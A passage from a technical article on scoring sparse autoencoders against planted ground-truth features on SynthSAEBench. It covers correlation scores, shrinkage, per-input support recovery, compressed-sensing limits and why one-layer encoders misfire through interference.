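The random error in the fourth row is about what SynthSAEBench would cause in a latent whose encoder row is its feature's own direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.036. The roughly 33 other features present, each with a strength near 4.5, therefore add an error with a spread of about 0.9, which is more than the feature's own strength varies. This is a rough estimate, and a trained encoder may do better. But it suggests that an SAE could score 0.98 on all inputs even if its outputs barely indicate whether a feature is strong or weak on a given input.

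The last two rows show that the correlation has the opposite bias to F1. F1 at zero counts every firing equally, whereas the correlation weights firings by their size, so many weak false alarms barely lower it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues similarly point out that MCC cannot distinguish an encoder that activates the wrong ten features from one that activates all hundred and relies on differences in size. They also warn that you can't tell from a low score whether the dictionary or the encoder is at fault.

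Features that occur together also raise the score. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built an encoder that mixed every true factor into every output. Its MCC rose towards 1 as they made the factors more correlated, although the mixing stayed the same. Hierarchies have the same effect in planted data. If "golden retriever" is present on a quarter of the inputs that contain "dog", and both are rare, a latent that tracks "dog" perfectly has a correlation of about 0.5 with "golden retriever".

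Like the direction score, a mean over matched pairs ignores features without a partner. Joshi and colleagues started with a perfect representation of ten factors and dropped some, and its MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one factor left.

### The chance level

Pairing by activity can find a match by luck, and Joshi and colleagues work out how high the resulting score is. For a representation of pure noise, each accidental correlation has a spread of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ inputs, and the largest of $m$ such values is around

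$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}} .$$

For 4,096 latents, the formula puts the chance score at 0.13 with 1,000 inputs and 0.004 with a million. In their experiments, noise scored 0.83 when there were as many outputs as factors and only twice as many samples as outputs. They call MCC unreliable once there is more than about one output for every ten samples. That ratio alone seems like the wrong guide for a large SAE, since 4,096 latents on 8,192 inputs have one output for every two samples, yet the formula puts chance at only 0.05.

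The formula is too optimistic for sparse latents, however, because it assumes that accidental correlations follow a bell curve, which requires both quantities to vary on most inputs. The single lucky firing that gave an F1 of 1 under activity pairing also gives a correlation of exactly 1. The sample therefore needs to include the rarest features many times, which a large total number of inputs doesn't guarantee.

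Joshi and colleagues recommend publishing an uninformative encoder's score next to the real one. For an SAE, a fair baseline would shuffle each latent's outputs across the inputs, which keeps its firing rate and typical strengths but breaks any link with the features. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) instead chooses the pairs on one half of the data and computes the score on the other.

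### Shrinkage

The first two rows of the table matter because one common way of training SAEs makes outputs too small. An L1 penalty adds to the training loss a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' outputs, so that training favours codes with few active latents. Suppose that one feature of strength $c$ is present, and that the decoder has its direction exactly, at length 1. The loss for an output $f$ is then

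$$(c - f)^2 + \lambda f ,$$

which is smallest at $f = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a feature of strength 4.5 gets an output of 3.5, and a feature weaker than 1 gets nothing. The penalty does two jobs with one number. It sets how strong a feature must be to register, and it takes the same amount off every feature that does. Raising it to suppress false firings therefore also distorts the correct ones.

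Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace this effect to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties in regression. In SAEs it is also called feature suppression. A more powerful encoder doesn't remove it, because the bias is in the objective. Per-input sparse coding, which solves for the best code on each input, also shrinks strengths when it uses an L1 penalty. FISTA, the solver that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use, subtracts a fixed amount from every value at each step.

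Researchers responded in 2024 by deciding whether a feature is present separately from estimating how strong it is. In the Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, one part of the encoder decides which latents are on and another estimates their outputs, and the sparsity penalty acts on the first part. Their JumpReLU, from the same year, does both with one raw score per latent, because its threshold decides only whether the latent fires. TopK needs no penalty on activation size, and O'Neill and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' finding that it prevents shrinkage.

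In the three-feature example, plain ReLU with biases of −0.9 shrinks the correct outputs from 1 to 0.1, but the correlations of latents 1 and 2 stay at exactly 1. Latent 3's correlation drops from 0.43 to −0.05 because its false output falls only from 1.4 to 0.5, leaving it five times as large as the correct output.

In 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described BatchTopK and JumpReLU as nearly equivalent leading designs, and neither puts an L1 penalty on outputs. However, none of the scores in their benchmark compare outputs with true strengths, so shrinkage would show only in explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. Explained variance is not very sensitive to shrinkage, falling by only 0.01 if every output is 10% too low and everything else is perfect.

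Two further numbers, both computed on the correct firings, detect shrinkage directly. One is the slope of the line through zero that best fits the outputs to the true strengths:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\,c(x)}{\sum_x c(x)^2} .$$

A slope of 1 means the scale is right on average. The latent that outputs half the true strength has a slope of 0.5, and the one that subtracts 1 has a slope of 0.78. The line has to pass through zero, because a regression with an intercept gives the second latent a slope of 1 and puts the whole shortfall in the intercept, −1. Anyone who fits an intercept has to report it too.

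The other number is the relative strength error, which is the root-mean-square difference between output and true strength divided by the root-mean-square true strength. It is 0.5 for the halving latent and 0.22 for the subtracting one. Unlike the slope, it also measures errors that average out. The latent with random error of spread 0.9 has a slope of about 1 and a relative error of 0.20. If the decoder's columns do not have length 1, the experimenter should first multiply each latent's output by the length of its column, because doubling a column and halving its latent's output leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

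Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate errors in strength from errors in which latents fire by correcting the strengths. They kept the latents that an SAE had activated on each input and used least squares to recompute the strengths that best reconstruct the activation. On data with 5,000 planted features, this made the results worse, and they concluded that the SAEs had activated the wrong latents.

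An improvement in mean strength correlation would have been harder to interpret, because the score can rise while some outputs become less accurate. In the three-feature example, all three latents fire on $d_1 + d_2$, and the smallest outputs that reconstruct it exactly are 0.58, 0.44 and 0.70. These outputs raise the mean strength correlation from 0.81 to 0.87, but latent 3 still fires without its feature, and the outputs of latents 1 and 2, which were correct, are now wrong.

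## How is the whole set of active latents on one input scored?

The scores so far evaluate one latent across many inputs. But people who use an SAE to explain a particular activation take one input and read its active latents as a list of the features present. In the three-feature example with the JumpReLU threshold of 0.9, the list for $d_1 + d_2$ contains latents 1, 2 and 3, although $d_3$ is absent.

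To score such a list, the experimenter replaces each active latent with its partner among the planted features. Call the resulting set $\hat S$ and the set of features actually present $S$. Researchers in sparse coding call $S$ the support, and the comparison support recovery. The strictest score, exact recovery, is 1 if $\hat S = S$ and 0 otherwise. Three others give partial credit:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S \cap \hat S|}{|S \cup \hat S|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap \hat S|}{|\hat S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap \hat S|}{|S|} .$$

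Jaccard overlap compares the set of features whose latents are active with the set of features present in the input, dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. Per-input precision is the share of active latents whose features are present, and per-input recall is the share of present features whose latents are active. The experimenter averages each score over inputs. If both sets are empty, all three ratios are 0/0, and it makes sense to count them as 1 because the SAE correctly activated no latents.

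In the example, the set of active latents exactly matches the set of active features on four of the five inputs. On $d_1 + d_2$, the two sets share two features and contain three in total, so their Jaccard overlap is 2/3. The mean overlap across the five inputs is 0.93, although latent 3 has an F1 of only 2/3.

Exact recovery of the whole set is hard to achieve when there are many features. The 4,096 probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on SynthSAEBench had an average accuracy of 99.98%, or about 0.8 wrong decisions per input. If the errors were independent, the probes would get the whole set right on only about 45% of inputs.

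The pairing rule also affects per-input scores. Barin-Pacela and colleagues pair latents with features one to one by decoder direction before computing per-input precision and recall. If two latents split a feature, each firing on some of its occurrences, only one can be paired with it, and the other's firings count as errors. A rule that lets latents share a feature gives both perfect scores, since one or the other fires whenever the feature is present.

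### Matching L0 is not enough

Tuning an SAE until its L0 equals the average number of planted features present (the true L0) can make the SAE worse. SynthSAEBench reports the two values side by side. In the example, the true L0 is 1 and the SAE's is 1.2. Raising latent 3's threshold from 0.9 to 1.2 makes the two equal but the SAE worse.

| Score | Latent 3's threshold at 0.9 | Latent 3's threshold at 1.2 |
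|---|---|---|
| Average L0 (true value: 1) | 1.2 | 1 |
| Inputs with the exact set | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean Jaccard overlap | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| F1 of latent 3 | 0.67 | 0 |

At the higher threshold, latent 3 no longer fires on $d_3$, where its output was 1. It still fires on $d_1 + d_2$, where its raw score is 1.4. The missed firing and the false firing cancel out in the average.

The number of active latents can even be right on every single input while the sets are wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on data with 5,000 planted features, 10 of them present at a time. It activated about 10 latents, as it should, but its per-input precision was 0.03. Choosing 10 features at random would give 0.002, so the SAE had learned something, yet on average it got less than one of the ten right. With 100 planted features, precision was 0.49. (A figure caption in the same paper puts TopK's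 precision at about 0.5 across all sizes, which contradicts the text for the largest ones.)

The right L0 also depends on the SAE's size. Chanin assumes that the 4,096-latent SAEs recommended for SynthSAEBench learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, which account for only about 25 of the 34 present on an average input. If each latent tracks a single feature, an SAE of this size with an L0 of 34 must therefore be firing some latents wrongly. Even Chanin's oracle, whose outputs are perfect, would have a per-input recall of only about 0.74 if the calculation included the features it has no latents for.

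### Two averages that hide different faults

A latent for a rare feature has little influence on an average over inputs. Suppose $d_3$ alone and $d_1 + d_2$ each made up 1% of the inputs in the example, instead of 20%. Latent 3 would still be wrong on half its firings, so its F1 would stay at 2/3. But the SAE's active latents would match the true features exactly on 99% of inputs, and its mean Jaccard overlap would be 0.997. Each error also lowers the overlap less when many features are present. If 34 features are present and the SAE misses one, the overlap on that input is 0.97.

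The average over latents hides the opposite fault, in which the SAE fails completely on a few inputs. Suppose an SAE activates an entirely wrong set of latents, of the right size, on one input in a hundred and is perfect on the rest. If the bad inputs are spread evenly over the features, every latent has a precision and recall of about 0.99, and the mean F1 is 0.99. But anyone who tries to interpret one of the bad inputs gets a list with no correct entry. The mean Jaccard overlap is also 0.99, so the average over inputs hides the fault too. The distribution of overlaps reveals it, because 1% of inputs have an overlap below one half.

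Such failures are likely on inputs that combine features in new ways. Barin-Pacela and colleagues test for them by leaving some combinations out of the training data. The first feature appears only alongside features from the first half of the list in training, and only alongside features from the second half in testing. A test set drawn the same way as the training data would contain none of these new combinations.

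### When could any method find the right set?

A low support score alone does not show that the SAE is at fault, because the activation may not contain enough information to determine which features are present. In the example, if every feature present has strength 1, the five inputs have five different activations, and a lookup table would get every set right. But if strengths can vary, the activation $(1, 1)$ could be either $d_1 + d_2$ or $0.25\,d_1 + 1.25\,d_3$. If the first is correct, the second has a Jaccard overlap of 1/3 with it, but an L1 penalty would favor the second because its total strength is smaller (1.5 versus 2).

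Mathematicians worked out when this can happen before SAEs existed, in the study of sparse solutions to systems of linear equations. Suppose two different codes, each with at most $K$ features present, give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\sum_i (c_i - c'_i)\, d_i = 0 ,$$

a sum with at most $2K$ non-zero terms. This is impossible if every set of $2K$ feature directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. So under that condition, an activation made from at most $K$ features has only one explanation with $K$ features or fewer. The condition is also necessary if strengths can be negative, because a set of $2K$ dependent directions can be split into two halves that produce the same activation.

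The smallest number of linearly dependent directions is called the spark, a term from Donoho and Elad's *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (2003). The condition is that the spark exceeds $2K$. In the example, any two directions are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the condition holds only for $K = 1$.

In $M$ dimensions the spark can't exceed $M + 1$. Directions drawn at random reach this maximum with probability 1 (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*). SynthSAEBench draws its directions at random in 768 dimensions and then adjusts them slightly to reduce overlap. If the adjustment leaves the spark at 769, any input with up to 384 features has a unique sparsest explanation. For an input with 34 features, any other exact explanation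 would need at least 735 features.

A sparsest solution can be unique and still be hard to find. There are about $10^{105}$ ways to choose 34 features from 16,384, and finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Computing the spark of a given dictionary is at least as hard.

### A guarantee from pairwise overlaps

A condition that is easier to check uses the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two different feature directions. If

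$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

the true code is the sparsest one, and two practical methods are certain to find it. One adds features greedily, one at a time. The other minimises the total strength, subject to reconstructing the activation exactly. Bruckstein and colleagues prove both results in their review. The greedy one is associated with work by Joel Tropp from 2004, and *Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases* gives related conditions for general dictionaries.

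The proof for the greedy method starts from the raw scores that an encoder would compute if its rows were the true directions. Let the strongest feature present have strength $c$. Its own direction contributes $c$ to its raw score, and each of the other $K - 1$ features can take away at most $\mu c$, so the score is at least $c\,(1 - \mu(K - 1))$. An absent feature can collect at most $\mu c$ from each of the $K$ present ones, a total of $\mu K c$. The strongest present feature is certain to beat every absent one if

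$$1 - \mu(K - 1) > \mu K ,$$

which rearranges to the condition above. The greedy method then recomputes the best strengths for the features chosen so far, subtracts their contribution, and repeats the comparison on what is left. An SAE encoder scores every latent once, so it doesn't get these later rounds.

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.8, the cosine between $d_2$ and $d_3$. The bound is 1.125, so the guarantee holds only when one feature is present. In SynthSAEBench, the average feature has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, so $\mu$, the maximum over all pairs, is at least 0.15. The bound is then at most 3.8, so the guarantee covers at most three features, while an average input has 34.

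Better-chosen directions would not close this gap. Bruckstein and colleagues quote a lower limit on the coherence of any $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N - M}{M(N - 1)}} .$$

For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the coherence $\mu$ is at least 0.035, so the coherence guarantee can't cover more than 14 features. It is this strict because it must hold for the worst possible input, where every overlap is as large as $\mu$ and all of them push in the wrong direction. For random directions, most overlaps are much smaller than $\mu$, and positive and negative ones partly cancel, so failing the coherence condition is weak evidence that recovery is impossible.

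### How many dimensions are usually enough

Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives a more realistic count. O'Neill and colleagues state it as

$$M > \mathcal{O}\!\left(K \log \frac{N}{K}\right).$$

A suitable method recovers the code with high probability if the number of dimensions exceeds some constant times $K \log(N/K)$, where $N$ is the total number of features and $K$ is the number present at once. The number of dimensions needed grows almost in proportion to $K$, but only logarithmically with $N$.

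The formula does not specify the constant. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimated it by varying the number of dimensions for dictionaries of 50 to 200 features with 3 to 10 present. A per-input solver that knew the true directions changed sharply from poor to near-perfect recovery at about $2K \ln(N/K)$ dimensions. For SynthSAEBench, with $K = 34$ and $N = 16{,}384$, that gives about 420 dimensions. The benchmark has 768, which should be enough to recover inputs with up to about 70 features. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller dictionaries, but the margin is comfortable, so low support scores on SynthSAEBench are probably not due to a lack of information in the activations.

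The count rests on the restricted isometry property, which requires that, for some small $\delta$ and every code $c$ with at most $2K$ non-zero strengths,

$$(1 - \delta)\,\|c\|^2 \;\le\; \Big\|\sum_i c_i d_i\Big\|^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta)\,\|c\|^2 .$$

When a few feature directions are scaled by their strengths and added, the result must be about as long as the vector of strengths, so that two different sparse codes can't produce the same activation. The example's directions fail this condition, because scaling them by 0.6, 0.8 and −1 and adding them gives the zero vector. Random directions satisfy it with high probability once there are enough dimensions. Nobody knows whether a language model's feature directions do. If related features such as "dog" and "golden retriever" point in similar directions, the count could be too optimistic for them.

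It also assumes that the method is given the true directions and searches for the best code on each input. An SAE has to learn its directions, and its encoder computes the code in a single pass, which adds further limits.

Finally, the basic theory assumes that the listed features explain the activation exactly. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that finding sparse codes from noisy data is unstable in general, but prove that recovery is stable when the code is sparse enough and the directions overlap little. A 4,096-latent SAE on SynthSAEBench faces a large error even though the benchmark adds no noise. On an average input, about nine active features have no latent. Together they contribute a vector of length about 13, while the whole activation has an average length of 28. Even with perfect directions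 for its 4,096 features, the SAE would have to identify the other 25 active features in the presence of this error.

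## Why can a latent point the right way and still fire at the wrong times?

A latent fires when its raw score is high enough, and every feature present on the input contributes to that score. Let $e$ be the latent's encoder row and $d_i$ the direction of the feature it should track. Substituting the recipe for planted activations into the encoder gives

$$\text{raw score} = \underbrace{c_i\,(e \cdot d_i)}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{k \neq i} c_k\,(e \cdot d_k)}_{\text{interference}} \;+\; \beta .$$

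The constant $\beta$ combines the latent's own bias with the effect of the offsets $b$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, and is the same for every input. The signal depends only on the tracked feature, and the interference depends on all the other features.

In the three-feature example, latent 3's score of 1 on $d_3$ comes entirely from signal and its score of 1.4 on $d_1 + d_2$ comes entirely from interference, but the output alone is not enough to tell which is which.

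The direction score ignores the encoder, so it does not limit the cross terms $e \cdot d_k$, which determine the interference. Even if a latent's encoder row equals $d_i$ exactly, its cross terms are $d_i \cdot d_k$, the overlaps between the planted features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) isolates this problem by assuming the SAE has already learned the true dictionary. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction still gives that feature's strength plus contributions from other features.

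### How large the interference is

An activation of length $\|a\|$ in $D$ dimensions spreads its squared length over $D$ perpendicular directions. Its component along a random direction therefore has a typical size of

$$\frac{\|a\|}{\sqrt{D}} .$$

For SynthSAEBench, whose activations have an average length of 28 in 768 dimensions, the typical interference from other features is about 1, close to the 0.9 estimated earlier from the overlaps of 33 other features. A typical signal is about 4.5 times that size. But on every input, each of an SAE's 4,096 latents could fire wrongly, and nearly all of their features are absent, so even a small error rate produces many false firings.

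The table's calculations use simplifying assumptions. Every latent reads exactly along its own feature's direction with a row of length 1. The interference follows a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 1.01. Feature strengths average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average input contains 25 of the 4,096 tracked features.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False firings per input | Appearances missed | Share of firings that are correct |
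|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.3% | 53 | 2% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 6 | 9% | 0.79 |
| 3.5 | 0.027% | 1 | 19% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.004% | 0.2 | 33% | 0.99 |

A threshold of half the typical strength gives about 50 false firings per input, more than the 34 features present. Raising it to 3.5 leaves one false firing but misses nearly a fifth of the true appearances. Weaker features are missed more often, with about a third of appearances missed for a feature with an average strength of 4 and about 9% for one with an average strength of 5. The direction score of this hypothetical SAE would be 1 at every threshold.

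These figures are rough, and a trained encoder can do better than reading along the feature's direction. Rearranging the planted directions would help very little, because random directions already have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.036, and the lower limit on coherence quoted earlier, 0.035 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, also applies to root-mean-square overlap. The benchmark is not unusually crowded either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google.

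More dimensions would help, because the interference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$ if the activations keep the same length. The activations would need about 1,900 dimensions for the threshold of 2.25 to give only one false firing per input. The earlier estimate for a per-input solver that knows the true directions was about 420. The benchmark has 768, so a latent that measures along one direction makes errors that such a solver could probably avoid.

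The missing step is explaining away, the statistical term for discounting evidence for one feature when other features already account for that evidence. On $d_1 + d_2$, the two features present fully explain latent 3's score of 1.4. A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder can't discount that score because it computes each latent's activation independently of the others.

### Bias and gain

An encoder has three ways to deal with interference. It can add a bias, lengthen its rows (a change in gain), or turn its rows away from the decoder directions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) separates these by starting from an SAE whose encoder rows equal its decoder directions and relaxing one constraint at a time.

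A negative bias has the same effect on firing as a higher threshold, with the trade-off shown in the table. With ReLU, it also shrinks the correct outputs, as described earlier.

Scaling up the encoder can undo the shrinkage. In the three-feature example with plain ReLU and biases of −0.9, multiplying every encoder row and bias by 10 brings the correct outputs back from 0.1 to 1 without changing which latents fire. But it also makes differences in feature strength 10 times larger in the output. A feature of strength 1.1 now gets an output of 11 − 9 = 2, and latent 3's false output on $d_1 + d_2$ becomes 14 − 9 = 5. Scaling works only when features have nearly constant strengths and little interference gets past the bias.

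### Why the best direction for reading is not the feature's direction

The encoder can also read along a different direction from the one the decoder writes. Consider data that contain only $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which appear independently. A latent for $d_3$ that reads along $d_3$ gets a raw score of 0.8 whenever $d_2$ is present alone. With the encoder row (5/3, 0), it gets 0 from $d_2$ and 5/3 × 0.6 = 1 from $d_3$. The latent then outputs the exact strength of $d_3$ on every input without a threshold, even though the cosine between its encoder row and its decoder direction is only 0.6.

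The general rule comes from asking which row best predicts a feature's strength from the activation, in the least-squares sense. If the strength is uncorrelated with the strengths of the other features, the answer is

$$e \;\propto\; \Sigma^{-1} d_i ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of $d_i$ that lie along directions of large variation. Common and strong features cause most of the variation, so the row leans away from them. In the two-feature case, the formula gives exactly the direction of (1.67, 0).

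When there are many features, leaning an encoder row away from some of them to reduce their interference also weakens its response to its own feature. Suppose a row in 768 dimensions is perpendicular to the 256 most common features, so that they contribute nothing to its score. If the feature directions are random, the cosine between the row and its own feature's direction drops to about 0.82. The row must then be 1.22 times as long to keep the signal at full strength, which makes the interference from the remaining features 22% larger. Total interference therefore falls only if the 256 common features caused more than a third of the variance of the interference.

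Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's logistic-regression probes probably succeed partly because they read along better directions. Under the table's assumptions, a latent that reads along its own feature's direction could reach an F1 of about 0.9 with the best threshold, for a feature of average frequency among the 4,096 most common, whereas the probes averaged 0.974.

A latent can therefore have a high cosine between its encoder row and its decoder direction and still detect its feature poorly. Latent 3 has a cosine of 1, but half its firings are wrong, while the encoder row (1.67, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 and makes no mistakes on its data.

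A good decoder doesn't guarantee a good encoder row either. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* notes that, given the latents' outputs, the condition for optimal reconstruction constrains the decoder but not the encoder. The paper also stresses that overlaps between encoder rows and decoder directions are asymmetric, unlike overlaps between decoder directions. In the two-feature data, the latent with row (1.67, 0) picks up nothing from $d_2$, but a latent for $d_2$ with row (0, 1) picks up 0.8 from $d_3$. A table of decoder overlaps would show 0.8 for both.

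### Why no encoder row can fix latent 3

Leaning away doesn't help in the full example, where $d_1$ also occurs. The strengths are correlated there because $d_3$ never appears with another feature, and the best least-squares row depends on that correlation. For latent 3, this row points along (1, 3). The raw score is then 3 for $d_3$, but also 3 for $d_2$ and 4 for $d_1 + d_2$.

No other row does better, whatever its threshold. The direction $d_3$ is a weighted average of three of the other inputs:

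$$d_3 = 0.2\, d_1 + 0.4\, d_2 + 0.4\,(d_1 + d_2) .$$

The weights add up to 1, so for any encoder row $e$,

$$e \cdot d_3 = 0.2\,(e \cdot d_1) + 0.4\,(e \cdot d_2) + 0.4\,\big(e \cdot (d_1 + d_2)\big) .$$

An average can't be larger than all the numbers that go into it, so whenever the score on $d_3$ is above the threshold, the score on at least one of the other three inputs is too. The latent then fires on that input even though its feature is absent. Adding a bias doesn't prevent this, because it shifts all the scores equally.

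This is the algebra behind the opening section's remark that $d_3$ lies inside the square formed by the other four inputs. A latent fires on one side of a straight line, and any half-plane that contains a point inside a square also contains at least one of its corners.

Latent 3's errors come from the form of the encoder, since the five inputs have different activations. The two coordinates of the activation sum to 0 for the empty input, 1 for $d_1$, 1 for $d_2$, 1.4 for $d_3$ and 2 for $d_1 + d_2$, so the rule "fire if the sum is between 1.2 and 1.8" is right on every input. But this rule needs two cut-offs, and a one-layer encoder gives each latent only one.

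TopK escapes the proof because its latents compete. Take *k* = 2, discard negative scores, and give the latents these rows and biases:

| | Row | Bias | Score on nothing | Score on d1 | Score on d2 | Score on d3 | Score on d1 + d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (10, 0) | −8 | −8 | **2** | −8 | −2 | **2** |
| Latent 2 | (0, 20) | −18 | −18 | −18 | **2** | −2 | **2** |
| Latent 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | **0.4** | 1 |

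The bold scores survive, and the latents fire correctly on all five inputs. Latent 3 still has a positive score on $d_1 + d_2$, but latents 1 and 2 score higher and fill both places. This is a crude form of explaining away. It depends on rows chosen by hand for five known inputs, and training might not find those rows.

### The amortisation-gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Their theorem compares a single feed-forward encoder with the best code that an optimiser could find for each input. It has these premises:

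- There are $N$ features, and an input can contain any combination of up to $K$ of them, at any strengths, with $K$ at least 2.
- The activations have $M$ dimensions, fewer than the number of features, so the features are in superposition.
- The directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, and $M$ is at least $K \log(N/K)$. Compressed sensing then says that the activation determines the code.
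- The encoder is linear-nonlinear, meaning that it multiplies the activation by one matrix and applies a function such as ReLU to each result.

The encoder has a non-zero amortisation gap, meaning that for some inputs it cannot recover the features exactly, although a method that solves for each input separately could.

The proof starts with the $N$ inputs that contain a single feature at strength 1. The raw scores of all $N$ latents on these inputs form a square table, where the entry in row $k$ and column $j$ is $d_k \cdot e_j$. For the outputs to be correct, each diagonal entry must be 1. The other entries are interference, and on these inputs they can be zero or negative because ReLU turns negative scores into zero.

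Inputs with two features remove this freedom. On $d_1 + d_2$, latent 1's raw score is $1 + d_2 \cdot e_1$. This must equal 1 because the strength of $d_1$ hasn't changed, so the cross term $d_2 \cdot e_1$ must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so every off-diagonal entry must be zero.

The table would then have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its $N$ rows would be linearly independent. But each row is the product of an $M$-dimensional direction with the encoder matrix, so at most $M$ rows can be linearly independent. Since $M$ is smaller than $N$, this is a contradiction.

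The restricted isometry property ensures that the problem has a solution, so that the failure is due to the encoder rather than the data. The proof doesn't use the property to reach the contradiction. O'Neill and colleagues write the proof without biases and say that it generalises. Adding biases doesn't change the result, because a latent whose output equals its feature's strength at two different strengths must have a total bias of zero. The argument also extends to JumpReLU and TopK, which pass on the raw score unchanged when a latent fires.

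The theorem shows that the gap is not zero, but not how large it is or how many inputs it affects. It is also about recovering exact strengths, which is a stricter standard than firing at the right times. In the opening section's example of three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, suppose each latent's row equals its own direction, the activation is plain ReLU, and up to two features are present, each with strength 1. A latent's score is 1 when only its feature is present, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when its feature is present with another, and zero or negative when its feature is absent. Every latent therefore fires at exactly the right times, even with three features in two dimensions. But the strengths are wrong, as the theorem requires, because when two features are present, each latent that fires outputs half of what it should.

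Correct firing here depends on the features having similar strengths. With strengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, latent 1's score is $c_1 - c_2/2$, so it stops firing once $d_2$ is twice as strong as $d_1$. In general, if one feature can be arbitrarily strong compared with another, a negative cross term will sometimes silence a latent whose feature is present, and a positive one will sometimes trigger a latent whose feature is absent. Correct firing alone then requires every cross term to be zero, which leads back to the contradiction. A one-layer encoder can therefore fire correctly on all sparse inputs only if the strengths stay within a limited range.

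*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that linear readouts need a number of dimensions that grows essentially as $K^2$, where $K$ is the number of features active at once. Compressed sensing needs growth only roughly in proportion to $K$. Adding a bias and a nonlinear activation to the linear readout doesn't help much. A worst-case calculation also gives $K^2$ growth. If the overlaps between features in $D$ dimensions are about $1/\sqrt{D}$ and all push a latent's score in the same direction, the interference from $K$ features of equal strength is $K/\sqrt{D}$ times the signal. Keeping it below half the signal requires more than $4K^2$ dimensions, or about 4,600 for SynthSAEBench, where $K = 34$.

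### When a single pass is enough

However, overlaps seldom all push in the same direction, so other theorems are more favourable to the same kind of encoder. Several predate the use of SAEs on language models. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) found that an autoencoder recovers its hidden signal best when the signal is very sparse and the weights overlap little.

Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, proved a version for firing alone. They split a latent's input into signal and interference, as above, and assume the following:

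- At most $K$ features are present, with independent positive strengths between $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ that average $m$.
- No two feature directions have an absolute cosine above $\mu$.
- Each encoder row is within a distance $\delta$ of its feature's direction.
- The encoder has a bias of $-2mK(\delta + \mu)$.

If the feature is present, its signal is at least $(1 - \delta)\,c_{\min}$. The interference can subtract at most $c_{\max} K (\delta + \mu)$, and the theorem requires the signal to be large enough to survive both this and the bias. If the feature is absent, the interference averages at most $mK(\delta + \mu)$, which is half of what it needs to overcome the bias. Because the interference is a sum of independent terms, it rarely gets that far above its average. The probability that it does is at most

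$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2 K m^2}{(c_{\max} - c_{\min})^2}\right) .$$

The bound applies to a single latent, so the chance of an error somewhere among thousands of latents can be much larger.

If every strength is equal and the rows are perfect, the requirement on the signal reduces to $K\mu \le 1/3$. SynthSAEBench has a coherence of at least 0.15, so the guarantee covers at most two features active at once there. The paper's simulations used up to 4,096 features in 100 dimensions, but also had at most about two present at once, with strengths spread evenly from 1 to 10. For those settings, the formula only shows that a latent's chance of a false alarm is below 18%. The theorem describes what happens as the number of features grows without limit, and provides little information about SAEs of ordinary size.

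Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, allow far more features when strengths are equally likely to be positive or negative. Their encoder uses a threshold of half the smallest strength, and its rows again start close to the true directions. With high probability, it recovers which features are present, and their signs, for $K$ up to about $n/\log n$ in $n$ dimensions. Contributions of opposite sign tend to cancel, so the interference grows like $\sqrt{K}$ rather than $K$.

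For positive strengths, which are the usual case for SAEs, their result requires $K$ to be at most of order $1/\delta^2$. They call this bound rather restrictive and suggest it may be a limitation of their analysis. ReLU also needs a negative bias within a certain range, while a hard threshold works without one.

SynthSAEBench would meet the condition on $K$ for signed strengths, since $768/\ln 768$ is about 116, but it would not meet the condition on overlaps. These must be below roughly $1/\log^2 n$, or 0.023 ignoring the unspecified constants, and in any set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions the largest overlap is at least 0.035. The rough estimate of 50 false firings per input at half the typical strength is consistent with this. A result that holds with high probability in very large dimensions may not hold at the size of an actual SAE.

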